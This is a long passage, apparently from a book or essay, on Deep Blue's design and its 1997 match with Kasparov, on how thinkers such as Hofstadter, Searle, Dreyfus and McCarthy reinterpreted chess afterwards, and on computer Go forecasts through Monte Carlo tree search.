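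Deep Blue had 30 ordinary IBM processors, each controlling 16 purpose-built chess chips, 480 in all. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. If all the chips had worked without a pause, the machine would have reached the billion positions per second planned in 1990, but in practice it sustained about 200 million.

In a typical search of 12 half-moves, one processor searched the first four, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips handled the last four and the quiescence search. The processors handled less than 1 per cent of the positions, but they selected which lines to search more deeply. They searched some forcing lines to a depth of about 40 half-moves.

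Each chip had an evaluation function built into its circuits. A fast part added up the large, simple terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. A slow part scored subtler things, including pinned and trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety. The chip skipped the slow part when the fast score was too far from the range that could affect the search, so it needed the slow part for only about 15 per cent of positions. The team could change the weight of each positional feature in software, and did so between games.

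Much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from human players. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked with the team full-time from August 1996, playing many positions against the machine and noting its mistakes. In *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times article, he gave the example of pawn exchanges that would open a column for a rook. Deep Blue always exchanged too early, because it gave the rook no credit until the column was open. The programmers made it award points for the rook before the column opened, so that it could wait. Three other grandmasters helped in the last two months, mainly with the opening book, the stored set of moves that the machine played at the start of a game without searching.

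### The 1997 match

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat described all six games in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997).

Kasparov won the first game without moving a piece beyond his own half of the board. He had prepared for a typical chess computer, which would grab material and play aimlessly when it had nothing concrete to calculate, and Deep Blue played much as he expected.

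In the second game Kasparov chose a closed position, which computers usually handled badly, and Deep Blue slowly squeezed him until he resigned. The move that bothered him most was a quiet bishop move (Be4). A more obvious queen move would have won material but given Kasparov active play, and he did not believe that a computer would see this. Schaeffer and Plaat explained that Deep Blue had first rated the queen move highest, but the move's score fell as the search went deeper. The machine then searched for about 15 minutes, five times its normal allowance, and found that the bishop move kept the gains without the drawbacks.

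The next day, people analysing the game on the internet found that Kasparov had resigned in a position he could have drawn by giving check repeatedly. Both he and the machine had missed this. Kasparov could not understand how a computer could find Be4 and then overlook what he considered an easy draw, and he suggested that a human might have intervened. But the machine's search was deep enough to cover the consequences of Be4 and slightly too shallow to find the draw, so a program with limited search depth could be expected to do both. The team's changes to the weights between games may also explain why the machine seemed so different from the one he had just beaten.

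IBM hurt its case by refusing during the match to show Kasparov the printouts of Deep Blue's analysis. Hoekenga writes that he received them the day after the match ended, but later that month Kasparov complained in Time that he still did not have the complete set. She found no real evidence of cheating.

The next three games ended in draws. Kasparov had the better position at some stage in each, and he missed at least one win in the fourth. In the fifth, Deep Blue let Kasparov's pawn advance and drew by perpetual check.

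The sixth game, on 11 May, lasted about an hour. Kasparov played the Caro-Kann, an opening he rarely used, and his seventh move, the pawn push 7...h6, allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a winning attack. He resigned after 19 moves. The Spectator (1997) pointed out that an openings manual Kasparov co-wrote in 1989 had already condemned the pawn move.

Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had accidentally played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Seirawan agreed in *1997 Rematch*, his commentary on the game, and described Kasparov's look of horror when Deep Blue sacrificed its knight. *Deep Blue Kasparov, 1997, Game 6* reports Hsu's theory that Kasparov's move was a deliberate gamble. Kasparov knew that commercial programs handled the sacrifice badly, and may have expected Deep Blue either to avoid it or to misplay the attack. In that case he was unlucky, because the sacrifice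 was in Deep Blue's opening book. Kasparov said that he had not felt like playing and that the earlier games had scared him.

Deep Blue won the match by 3½ to 2½. Schaeffer and Plaat still thought Kasparov had played the better chess, and that the machine had yet to show it could beat the other leading grandmasters. Their view seems reasonable, since Kasparov lost one of the six games because of a blunder in the opening and resigned another in a drawn position.

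### Was it brute force?

*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two short articles that give opposite explanations for Deep Blue's win. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who commentated on the match, credited "brute calculating ability". This matches the common explanation that Deep Blue won by brute-force search, which means choosing a move by examining very many possible continuations with little selection among them. Herbert Simon, who had made the 1957 forecast, and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited added chess knowledge.

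Simon and Munakata based their argument on what had changed since 1996. The machine was twice as fast, but they estimated that each extra half-move multiplied the work by four or five. Doubling the speed therefore added at most 0.5 half-moves, and only about 0.4 with the factor of six used above. At 200 points per half-move, that is worth 80 to 100 points. Yet every grandmaster who watched noticed a qualitative change in the machine's play, especially that it now played differently in different types of position.

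The scores are consistent with this. Under the usual rating formula, Deep Blue performed about 120 points below Kasparov in 1996 and about 60 points above him in 1997. The extra speed would explain only around half of that improvement. But each match had just six games, so luck could account for much of the difference.

Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, reached the same conclusion from different evidence. He told The New York Times that Fritz, a commercial program running on a machine about a thousand times less powerful, found 80 per cent of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute. It found most of the others in six to eight hours, but never found about 1 per cent. "It's the programming," he said. This is weaker evidence than he thought, because Fritz would have needed about 50 hours to match three minutes of calculation by a machine a thousand times more powerful. Some of the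 moves it missed may have required only a deeper search.

The best evidence that Deep Blue's evaluation function contributed to its strength comes from a test in early 1997. Because of a hardware fault, the single chip being tested ran at 7 to 14 per cent of its normal speed, which made it about as fast as the best commercial program on a desktop PC. According to Hsu, it won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs. He calculated with about 95 per cent confidence that it was at least 200 points stronger in games between machines, but warned that the result was no guide to real playing strength. Since the speeds were similar, the advantage must have come from something else. Hsu noticed that the chip kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in its opponents, which suggests that the advantage came from its evaluation function.

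Simon and Munakata were probably right about what changed between the two matches, although Simon had a stake in the answer because he had argued for decades that expertise depends on knowledge and selective search. That doesn't mean speed was unimportant. The 1996 machine had much less knowledge, yet it won a game against Kasparov and drew two more, and nobody has suggested that one slow chip would have beaten him. In 1990, Hsu and colleagues expected that speed alone would produce a serious challenger and that other improvements would enable it to win, which is roughly what happened, though they got the date wrong.

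"Brute force" fairly describes Deep Blue's main search, which considered nearly every legal move to a depth of about 12 half-moves. The term doesn't cover the selective extensions, the opening book or the evaluation function, all of which contributed to the result.

### Which of the earlier claims fell

Deep Blue's victory refuted Hofstadter's claim that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. Later programs ruled out the objection, still possible in 1997, that beating Kasparov once is different from beating anyone. Schaeffer, writing for ChessBase around 2020, put the ratings of the best programs at almost 4000.

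Kasparov had made a similar claim himself. After beating Deep Thought in 1989, he said that a computer able to defeat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and "write the best plays", and added, "That's impossible." His remark goes further than Hofstadter's because it implies that no computer could ever become champion. Of the chess predictions covered here, it comes closest to claiming that something was impossible in principle, though he made it off the cuff after an easy win. His loss to Deep Blue refuted it, and Hoekenga observes that Deep Blue could do none of the other things on his list.

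Deep Blue's win also refuted Hearst's claim that a program would need something like human pattern perception. Deep Blue did recognise patterns, such as a weak pawn structure, and adjusted its scores accordingly, but people had defined those patterns one by one, and the chips checked them mechanically across millions of positions. Even Simon and Munakata, who gave the machine's knowledge as much credit as anyone, wrote that it was still far behind humans in pattern recognition.

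Dreyfus had made several claims, and Deep Blue refuted one of them outright, his forecast that digital computers would be able to play chess only to a small extent. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and although its chips were specialised, an ordinary processor could have done the same work more slowly.

Two of Dreyfus's supporting arguments also failed. He complained that heuristics either discard good moves or leave too many to examine. Alpha-beta pruning answers the first half of this complaint, because it skips only moves that cannot change the result of the search. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, dates the technique to the 1950s, so it existed when Dreyfus was writing. The second half, the number of moves left to examine, was a real problem in 1965, and the number of positions still grows about sixfold with each half-move. Dreyfus underestimated how deeply faster hardware could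 search despite that growth.

Deep Blue's chips also avoided his dilemma about scoring, in which a program must either use crude separate terms or get caught in an endless loop. They first calculated how much the king's safety mattered from the pieces left on the board, and then scaled the king-safety score accordingly. One factor can depend on another without any loop if the program calculates them in a fixed order.

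Deep Blue's win did not refute Dreyfus's account of how people "zero in" on promising moves before they calculate. In 1938 Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, asked players of different strengths to think aloud. He found that grandmasters examined better possibilities than players one level below them, but no more of them. Simon and Munakata estimated that people examine at most about 1,000 branches for a move, whereas Deep Blue examined up to 40 billion positions.

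In 1997 Dreyfus was also still right that nobody knew how to program this ability. Before the rematch, IBM's team tried to adapt software for finding similar genetic sequences so that Deep Blue could recognise when a position resembled one from an old grandmaster game. This failed because a difference on one square can change everything. A year earlier the programmer Joe Hoane had told Horgan that techniques for mimicking human judgement had "failed miserably", and that the team still had no idea how to do it. Dreyfus was wrong to think that a digital computer could not play top-level chess without this ability.

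## How chess was reclassified after Deep Blue

People were already reclassifying chess in February 1996, fifteen months before Deep Blue won a match. The machine had beaten Kasparov in one game but lost the match. In a New York Times article, also printed in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, researchers and philosophers discussed what to make of the one win. Anyone who gave up a belief about chess that month did so while the human champion was still ahead.

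### Hofstadter withdraws one claim and keeps another

Hofstadter told the newspaper, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a chess player can bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

Douglas Hofstadter reclassified chess openly. In 1979 he had speculated in print that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. No program had yet disproved this when he gave up the idea behind it and said that he had been wrong.

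His next remarks look more suspicious. He no longer thought chess was as lofty as music and writing, which he said require a soul. He called chess "cerebral and intellectual" but said it did not deal with mortality, resignation and joy, as music does. He would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level.

But Hofstadter had already treated music as a standard before Deep Blue. In a passage reproduced by arj.no (2006), he quotes what he wrote about it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He had expected it to be a long time before composing programs produced new kinds of beauty. The idea that a twenty-dollar music box might soon produce pieces worthy of Chopin or Bach was, he wrote, a "grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". According to a UC Santa Cruz press release (1996), he believed in the early 1980s that a program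 would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness, to compose deep and original music or become world chess champion. So he started with both standards, then dropped chess and kept music. He may have added literature later.

A better criticism is that being wrong about chess should have made him less sure about music, since he had believed much the same thing about both. He later separated them on the grounds that chess lacks emotional depth. That reason may be sound, but he gave it only after the machine had won a game.

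To his credit, Hofstadter then examined his claim about music. David Cope, a composer at Santa Cruz, had written a program called EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence) that composed in other people's styles. In *Sounds Like Bach*, published in Outlook India, Hofstadter described its progress from short inventions and mazurkas to whole sonatas and symphonies. He wondered whether someone could capture a composer's shallower trademarks and still miss the essence, and how far listeners fool themselves when a familiar gesture reminds them of a composer. The distinction is fair, but it could protect his claim from any evidence unless listeners can tell shallow style from deep.

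### Searle and perfect information

The philosopher John Searle, of the University of California, Berkeley, told the same newspaper that mathematically chess is "a trivial game because there's perfect information about it", meaning that nothing is hidden from either player. Searle pointed out that every position therefore has an optimal move, which is not true of football or war. He thought a machine that beat people at chess was no more important than a pocket calculator that beat them at arithmetic.

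Searle's earlier work suggests that a machine's success at chess was not his reason for playing the game down. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a BBC lecture, Searle (1984) set out his Chinese room argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book for matching symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer running a program has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program is not enough to understand Chinese, or anything else. Searle stressed that the argument did not depend on the state of technology or on how fast computers could calculate.

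Searle took the same position in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), adding that he had not tried to show that only biological brains can think. In 1999, after Deep Blue's victory, he adapted the argument to chess in *The New York Review of Books*. In this version, the man in the room wins chess games by following a rule book, without knowing that he is playing chess.

Searle had made an in-principle claim, but it was about minds, and he had never offered chess or any other performance as a test of it. Deep Blue's win therefore could not refute his view, and he did not change it. For the same reason, no machine's failure could have supported it.

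Searle's point about perfect information is much weaker than his Chinese room argument, which doesn't depend on it. Knowing that an optimal move exists does not help anyone find it, as Shannon's arithmetic had shown, and Deep Blue did not solve chess. The point also suggests that a game with hidden information would be a more serious test, and Searle contrasted chess with poker and bridge when Hoekenga interviewed him in 2007. But by the Chinese room argument, a computer that won at poker would understand no more than one that won at chess.

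The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that people would respond to a machine's victory by saying that chess was not really important. In a 1999 article, Searle replied that he did not see why they should, but he also called chess trivial. The two statements are compatible because he meant that chess is trivial in mathematical game theory, not that it is unimportant to people, though the word "trivial" could still sound like the response Kurzweil had predicted.

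### Simon's verdict and Saffo's question

Herbert Simon gave the opposite answer in 1996, telling the newspaper, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." He believed human thought consisted of a great capacity for recognition and an ability to search selectively. He saw both in Deep Blue, mixed with brute force in different proportions. He also admitted that in 1957 he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people.

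The proportions were very different, as Simon's later estimates with Munakata showed. He could still call this thinking, since he had said in 1957 that machines could already think. But that makes his verdict less impressive as a judgement on Deep Blue, because if the weak programs of 1957 were thinking, a machine hardly needed to beat Kasparov to qualify.

Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster at the Institute for the Future in California, expected people to find another test. "What's the new arbitrary measure?" he asked. He suggested a computer that plays Go, or one that can fill in a tax form without triggering an audit. He implied that chess had been an arbitrary measure too, but he was predicting that people would change the test, not changing it himself.

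In *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), Selmer Bringsjord, who was building a story-writing program called Brutus.1, proposed a more precise replacement for chess as a test. A computer and a human author would each get the same opening sentence and write a story of fewer than 500 words. The machine would win if a judge could not tell which story it had written. Bringsjord predicted that no machine would ever match first-rate storytellers, because a good storyteller has to be conscious. He was making a claim about what is possible in principle, but later events could refute it because he had specified a test.

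### Can chess be played without a mind?

Before the last game of the 1997 match, Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, argued in Time that a machine could beat the world champion without having a mind, even though no human being could do so without great intelligence. He reasoned that people also need their minds to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, we conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind.

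Gelernter rejected the premise in Shannon's dilemma that skilful chess requires thinking. His comparison shows that this position is defensible, because nearly everyone already accepts that a machine can do arithmetic without thinking. But the comparison works only for readers who already believe that Deep Blue had no mind, so it does not show that they are right. To support that belief, Gelernter argued separately that the machine wanted, feared and enjoyed nothing.

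He then thought computers could probably learn to fake any kind of human behaviour eventually. He wrote that they might one day produce vivid prose or fluent poetry but would still "have nothing to say". His view, like Searle's, was therefore one that no future performance could refute, but he at least stated it in advance.

McDermott, also at Yale, agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but his reason was that it was too narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. In the same article, he still called it "a 'little bit' intelligent", because it knew a tremendous amount about a tiny area. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

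Hofstadter had used the same comparison a year earlier to reach the opposite conclusion. He compared playing chess to flying and thinking to flapping, so a machine could play chess without thinking, just as a plane flies without flapping its wings. McDermott compared flying to thinking about chess, and flapping to the human way of doing it. The two could agree on everything Deep Blue did and still disagree about whether to call it thinking.

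The complaint that machines were narrow was old by then. Papert had accepted it in 1968, and van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, traces it to René Descartes in the seventeenth century. Descartes proposed to tell people from machines by whether they could hold a conversation and whether they could do many kinds of things. Deep Blue fails both tests. Van Gelder nevertheless thought it had real intelligence of a formal kind, which works in well-defined, self-contained domains, but no common sense. This seems a sensible description, though it leaves open how much the formal kind is worth.

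### "It is only search"

Many commentators dismissed Deep Blue in 1997 because it only searched through moves. This objection does not discredit the result, because a player wins at chess by making better moves, however it finds them. It is an objection to the method, and its strength depends on what people conclude from it.

McDermott disputed the claim that a machine which searches "blindly" cannot be intelligent. He argued that any genuine explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. Nobody thinks that a single neuron understands chess. He asked readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right one "just occurs" to the player, and we call this insight. If a computer did the same, we would see it laboriously checking 10,000 positions and call it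 blind.

This argument is strong and adds to Brooks's explanation of the AI effect. We can inspect a machine's steps but are unaware of most of the steps in our own thinking.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in MIT Technology Review (2007). He described Kasparov's brain as a massively parallel search engine that was very good at ignoring unlikely moves, and wrote that there was no evidence yet that its methods were very unlike Deep Blue's. That claim is too strong, because De Groot's experiments are evidence of a difference, and Dennett himself granted that the two search trees must have had dramatically different shapes. McDermott, more cautiously, tended to agree that grandmasters do not search as Deep Blue did, and claimed only that their real method would look just as blind if someone programmed it.

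The complaint about search is stronger as a forecast that the method will not transfer to other tasks. According to Hoekenga, the pattern-recognition researcher David Stork suggested in an essay just before the 1997 match that a victory for Deep Blue would end the period in which brute force solved interesting problems in AI. Because he wrote before the match, he could not have been explaining away its result. Later experience with problems such as vision could also test his forecast, but not the claim that search is not really thinking.

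The AI effect came partly from within the field, and some of the people who played down Deep Blue had helped to build it. Charles Krauthammer's column *Be Afraid* (Washington Examiner, 1997) quotes the programmer Joe Hoane as saying that Deep Blue was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way" and won by sheer speed of calculation. Hoane undersold the machine, because the team had put a great deal into its evaluation function. Van Gelder suspected that IBM had a commercial motive for such denials, since it would not want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein. Korf objected to the denials at the time because Deep Blue's techniques were classic AI.

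Deep Blue alarmed Krauthammer. He argued that it had passed a Turing test for chess in the second game, because grandmasters said they would have taken it for a great human player. He admitted that "for chess only" was a very big caveat.

### Dennett accuses Dreyfus

The day after the match, Dennett and Dreyfus appeared together on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Dreyfus called the win a significant achievement for fast calculation, but thought it had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the way people are. He argued that a computer can in principle run through the possibilities in chess because the game is cut off from the rest of life. But in everyday life, he said, people have to work out which facts are relevant, and they do so partly through having bodies and emotions.

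Dennett replied that it was now time for the sceptics "to start moving the goal posts", and that Dreyfus was doing so. He said Dreyfus had been sure thirty years earlier that no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus rightly denied this.

The standard that Dreyfus defended in 1997 dated from at least 1965, when his table put natural language in its hopeless category. But he also told viewers that "everybody knew that eventually computers would win at chess", without mentioning how little he had expected of them in 1965. He had dropped chess as a test without adding a new one, and he never admitted the forecasting error.

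Dennett was working with Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on Cog, a humanoid robot, and agreed with Dreyfus that real intelligence needs a body. To settle the matter in advance, he then asked Dreyfus to name some tasks that Cog could never do, and to promise not to object later about whether it had done them "in the right style".

Dreyfus answered that Cog would never understand natural language if its builders programmed it with symbolic rules, but he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent. His prediction covered only one method, so a machine built another way could succeed without proving him wrong. Dennett had wanted to rule out exactly this kind of escape. The answer was still fair, because Dreyfus had long objected to a particular way of programming computers, and he had said on the record in 1997 which kind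 of machine would not count against him.

Dennett and Dreyfus disagreed less about Deep Blue than their exchange suggests. Dennett thought it could try to trick Kasparov, and Dreyfus did not. But Dennett also called computer chess an offshoot from the most interesting work in AI, largely for the reasons Dreyfus had given.

### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and had lost the bet with David Levy, was among those most disappointed by how Deep Blue had won, though he was not a sceptic about machines. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) cites a Russian colleague's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, a reference to the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. In that case, he wrote, we would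 have some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

He named three things that human players do and that programmers had given up or never solved:

- People examine only promising moves. Early programs did too, but programmers dropped this around 1969 because the programs sometimes threw away good moves.
- People who have rejected a move in one position can reject a similar move in a similar position without starting again. An early Soviet program could do this, whereas the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times.
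- People divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and then consider how the parts interact.

To show why the last one matters, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play almost as well as on a normal board, but that existing programs could not search deeply. He proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing power, perhaps one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

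McCarthy (1989) had made this complaint before Deep Blue's success, writing in a draft that chess programming rarely pursued scientific objectives and had become more like a sport and a business. He objected to how little researchers had learned from the machine and did not dispute that it had won. He was probably right that they had learned little about human thought, but they had learned something important about chess, that a player can reach the top without most of the thinking humans do.

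### Kasparov's changing accounts

Kasparov repeatedly changed his description of Deep Blue. After the first game in 1996, he wrote in his Time essay *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. He was struck by a pawn sacrifice that he might have played himself but thought no computer would make.

Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line until it won the pawn back six moves later, so for the machine it was no sacrifice. This reassured him, although the move was as good as before and only his knowledge of how the machine found it had changed. He had gone through the reaction that Brooks described in a short time. Kasparov himself asked whether a move can be intelligent if a computer makes it for completely different reasons than a human would, but said he had no time to answer during the match.

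In 1997 Kasparov again met moves he could not explain. Krauthammer reports that he spoke darkly of the "hand of God" after the second game, and said after the match that he was scared when he saw something well beyond his understanding. According to The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, he also said it was time for Deep Blue to start playing "real chess", and guaranteed that he would then tear it to pieces. Yet his adviser Frederic Friedel told the same programme that Kasparov thought the machine showed intelligent behaviour. Friedel said Kasparov thought it was only semantics to call a performance intelligent if a curtain opened to reveal a person, but number crunching if it revealed a box.

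Kasparov's accounts are hard to reconcile, and he gave some of them when he was tired and had just lost. His comment about real chess comes closest to changing the standard after the fact, since he had accepted the match as a serious contest. In these remarks he never withdrew his 1989 claim that a computer able to beat the champion could also write the best plays.

The table compares what each person had said before with what they said afterwards.

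| Person | View before | View after | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hofstadter | Only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess; deep music would need the same | Chess does not require thought; music and literature do | Openly corrected himself on chess; music was an old standard |
| Searle | Running a program is never enough for a mind, however well it performs | Deep Blue understands nothing; chess is mathematically trivial | Consistent; never set chess as a test |
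| Simon | Machines already think; one will be champion by 1967, through selective search | Deep Blue thinks, though it relied more on brute force than he expected | Kept his view of thinking and admitted his errors about date and method |
| Saffo | No earlier claim about chess found | People will choose a new arbitrary measure, perhaps Go | Predicted a change of standard |
| Gelernter | No earlier claim about chess found | Chess, like arithmetic, can be done without a mind | Reclassified chess, but no evidence that he moved a standard of his own |
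| McDermott | Computers are many years from challenging the best players | Deep Blue is narrow, but a little bit intelligent | Admitted his forecast was wrong |
| Dreyfus | Digital computers can handle chess only to a small extent; language is beyond them | Everybody knew computers would win at chess; symbolic programs will not understand language | Kept his standard for language, but did not admit his error about chess |
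| McCarthy | Computer chess has become a sport and a business | Deep Blue's win shows how little we understand about intelligence | Consistent |
| Kasparov | A computer that beats the champion could also write the best plays | Variously a new kind of intelligence, mere calculation, and not yet "real chess" | Shifted repeatedly, without withdrawing his 1989 claim |

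## What was said about computer Go before AlphaGo

In 1996 Paul Saffo suggested Go as the next test for computers, and journalists were using it as one within weeks of Deep Blue's victory. Over the next two decades programmers, players and scientists made many forecasts, mostly about when a machine would win or which methods would not work. None of the people quoted below said that a machine could never beat the best players, although the word "impossible" does appear.

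### The rules and the argument from size

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Much of the skill is in judging which groups will survive.

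The usual argument for Go's difficulty starts from the number of possible games. With about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, Go has 250¹⁵⁰ possible games, or roughly 10³⁶⁰. Chess, with about 35 moves per turn and 80 turns, has 35⁸⁰, or roughly 10¹²³. *AlphaGo* (2016), Google's announcement of its program, made a similar comparison and concluded that brute-force methods "don't have a chance" at Go.

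But Google was describing programs that search all possible sequences of moves, and Shannon had shown in 1950 that such a search is impractical in chess too. Deep Blue stopped its main search after about 12 half-moves, so the total number of possible chess games hardly mattered.

A fairer comparison is how long a computer would take to look equally far ahead in each game. The science writer George Johnson worked this out in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997). After pruning, a chess program looking 14 half-moves ahead might consider 50 or 60 billion possibilities, which would take a machine of Deep Blue's speed about five minutes. In Go, where he assumed 200 possible moves per turn, the figure is about ten thousand trillion (10¹⁶), and the same machine would need a year and a half for each move.

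That is a roughly 200,000-fold difference. If computers kept doubling in speed every two years, they would close the gap in about 35 years, and better pruning could shorten the wait. So size was a real problem, but programmers could expect to overcome it.

Evaluating positions was a worse problem for Go programs than looking ahead. A chess program can get a rough but useful evaluation by counting pieces, because the side with more is usually winning. Hans Berliner, a computer chess expert, told Johnson that at world championship level the loss of one pawn may decide the game 99 per cent of the time, whereas a Go player can lose a whole battle at the edge of the board and carry on elsewhere. Counting stones or territory is of little use in Go, since a single move can turn a large enclosure into a captured one. Johnson concluded that even the year-and-a-half search would give a computer no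 significant advantage.

Results on small boards suggest that evaluating positions was a bigger obstacle for Go programs than the number of possible positions. A chart in *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) puts that number at 10⁴⁵ for chess, 10¹⁷² for full-size Go and 10³⁸ for Go on the 9-by-9 board that beginners use. Yet no program beat a world-class professional on the small board without a handicap until August 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue's win. If the number of positions had been the main obstacle, computers should have mastered small-board Go before chess. The comparison is imperfect, because chess had attracted far more effort and even a small Go board offers up to 81 possible moves per turn.

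### From Good's article to "a hundred years"

In *The Mystery of Go*, an article for New Scientist, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) expected that it would be "even more difficult" to program a computer to play a reasonable game of Go than of chess. It was another three years before anyone had a program that could beat even a beginner. Experienced players often could not explain to a beginner why one move was better than another. They might say that a move looked influential or was too timid. Good wrote that a computer could use such judgements if someone could express them in precise quantities, but hardly anyone had made progress on this.

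Good was comparing the difficulty of two tasks, and he was right about which was harder. He also noted that, instead of writing down the principles of good play, programmers could design a program that learned. He cannot have thought Go was permanently beyond machines, because in another passage from 1965, reprinted in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), he discussed a machine that would far surpass people in every intellectual activity. Dreyfus was more pessimistic that year, and put Go with chess among the games that digital computers could handle only to a small extent.

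The most famous forecast is in Johnson's 1997 article. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go fan, told Johnson that it "may be a hundred years", or perhaps longer, before a computer beat people at Go. It took less than nineteen years. Hut was badly wrong, even allowing for the "may", but his claim was only about when computers would win.

Hut based his estimate on how weak the programs were. He said that a reasonably intelligent person could beat all of them after a few months of learning the game. He was probably right about that. The website computer-go.info, which records matches between people and Go programs, lists a 1998 game in which Martin Müller, a strong amateur, let the program Many Faces of Go place 29 stones before he began, and still won. But Hut made the mistake that Papert had found in Dreyfus's reasoning about chess, which was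 to treat the weakness of existing programs as good evidence of how long a better idea would take to arrive.

In the same article, David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, made a claim about one particular method: "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go." He said a program had to "play smart like a person". His own program recognised about 1,100 patterns and used about 200 strategic concepts, such as attacking a weak group, to cut the 200 or so possible moves down to five or ten. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in a survey of computer Go, also concluded that the methods behind strong programs for other games were useful but would not produce a strong Go program without new ones. They were right, and Fotland was right about brute force, but the programs that made the next big advance played nothing like a person.

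### The Ing prize and Tromp's bet

Two offers of money give a better picture than the quotations do, because both had exact terms.

From 1985 to 2000, the Ing Foundation in Taiwan sponsored an annual computer Go tournament, and the winning program could then play young trainee professionals for further prizes. At first the program received a large handicap, in the form of extra stones placed on the board before play began. The prizes rose as the handicap shrank, up to 40 million Taiwanese dollars (about $1.4 million) for winning a match on equal terms. Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991. HandTalk won the 15- and 13-stone prizes in 1995 and the 11-stone prize in 1997, but no program ever won the nine-stone prize.

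Johnson wrote that winning the top prize "may be an impossible dream". He meant an offer that expired in 2000, so this too was a claim about timing, and it was correct. The unclaimed million dollars shows that programs were very weak in the 1990s, but the prize did not test what they might do later.

In 1997 Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan, the first of the advanced amateur grades. John Tromp, a computer scientist who played just below that level, thought the experts were too optimistic and wondered whether they would give such early dates with $1,000 at stake. According to computer-go.info, he said he would happily bet that he "won't be beaten in a 10 game match before the year 2011". Cook accepted the bet.

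Tromp won the bet in the last days of December 2010, beating Many Faces of Go by four games to none. In a rerun in January 2012, he lost to the program Zen by three games to one. Like David Levy in chess, he had specified an opponent and a deadline, and his prediction was correct. But it would probably have failed if the deadline had been about a year later, and programs had improved enormously since he made the bet.

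### How random games replaced an evaluation function

The improvement came mostly from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges moves by sampling many continuations and samples promising moves more often. Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, introduced it in 2006 in his program Crazy Stone. Earlier researchers, including Bouzy, had tried to judge a move by playing random games from it and counting the wins, and Coulom combined this approach with a search tree.

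Schaeffer and his co-authors, who worked on a program called Fuego, explained the basic version. From the current position, the program repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

1. It follows the tree of moves it has built so far down to a position at the edge.
2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed through in the tree, and discards the random moves.
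4. It adds one new position to the tree.

If random games starting with move A are won 73 per cent of the time, and those starting with move B only 54 per cent, A is probably better. A finished game is easy to score, so the program never has to work out who is ahead partway through. This removed the obstacle that Good and Johnson had described, without requiring anyone to put expert judgement into numbers.

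The program also has to decide where to spend its samples. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a widely used rule, known as UCT. It gives each move the score

*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the program has sampled the move, *w* is how many of those samples it won, *N* is the number of samples for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant that the programmer chooses. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the program has hardly tried.

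Suppose *c* is 1, and the program has won 60 of 100 samples with one move and 5 of 10 with another. The first move scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the second scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program samples the second move next, despite its lower win rate. As samples accumulate, the second term in each sum shrinks and the win rate counts for more. When time runs out, a program typically plays the move with the most wins. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that 65,000 wins in 100,000 tries are safer evidence than 7 in 10.

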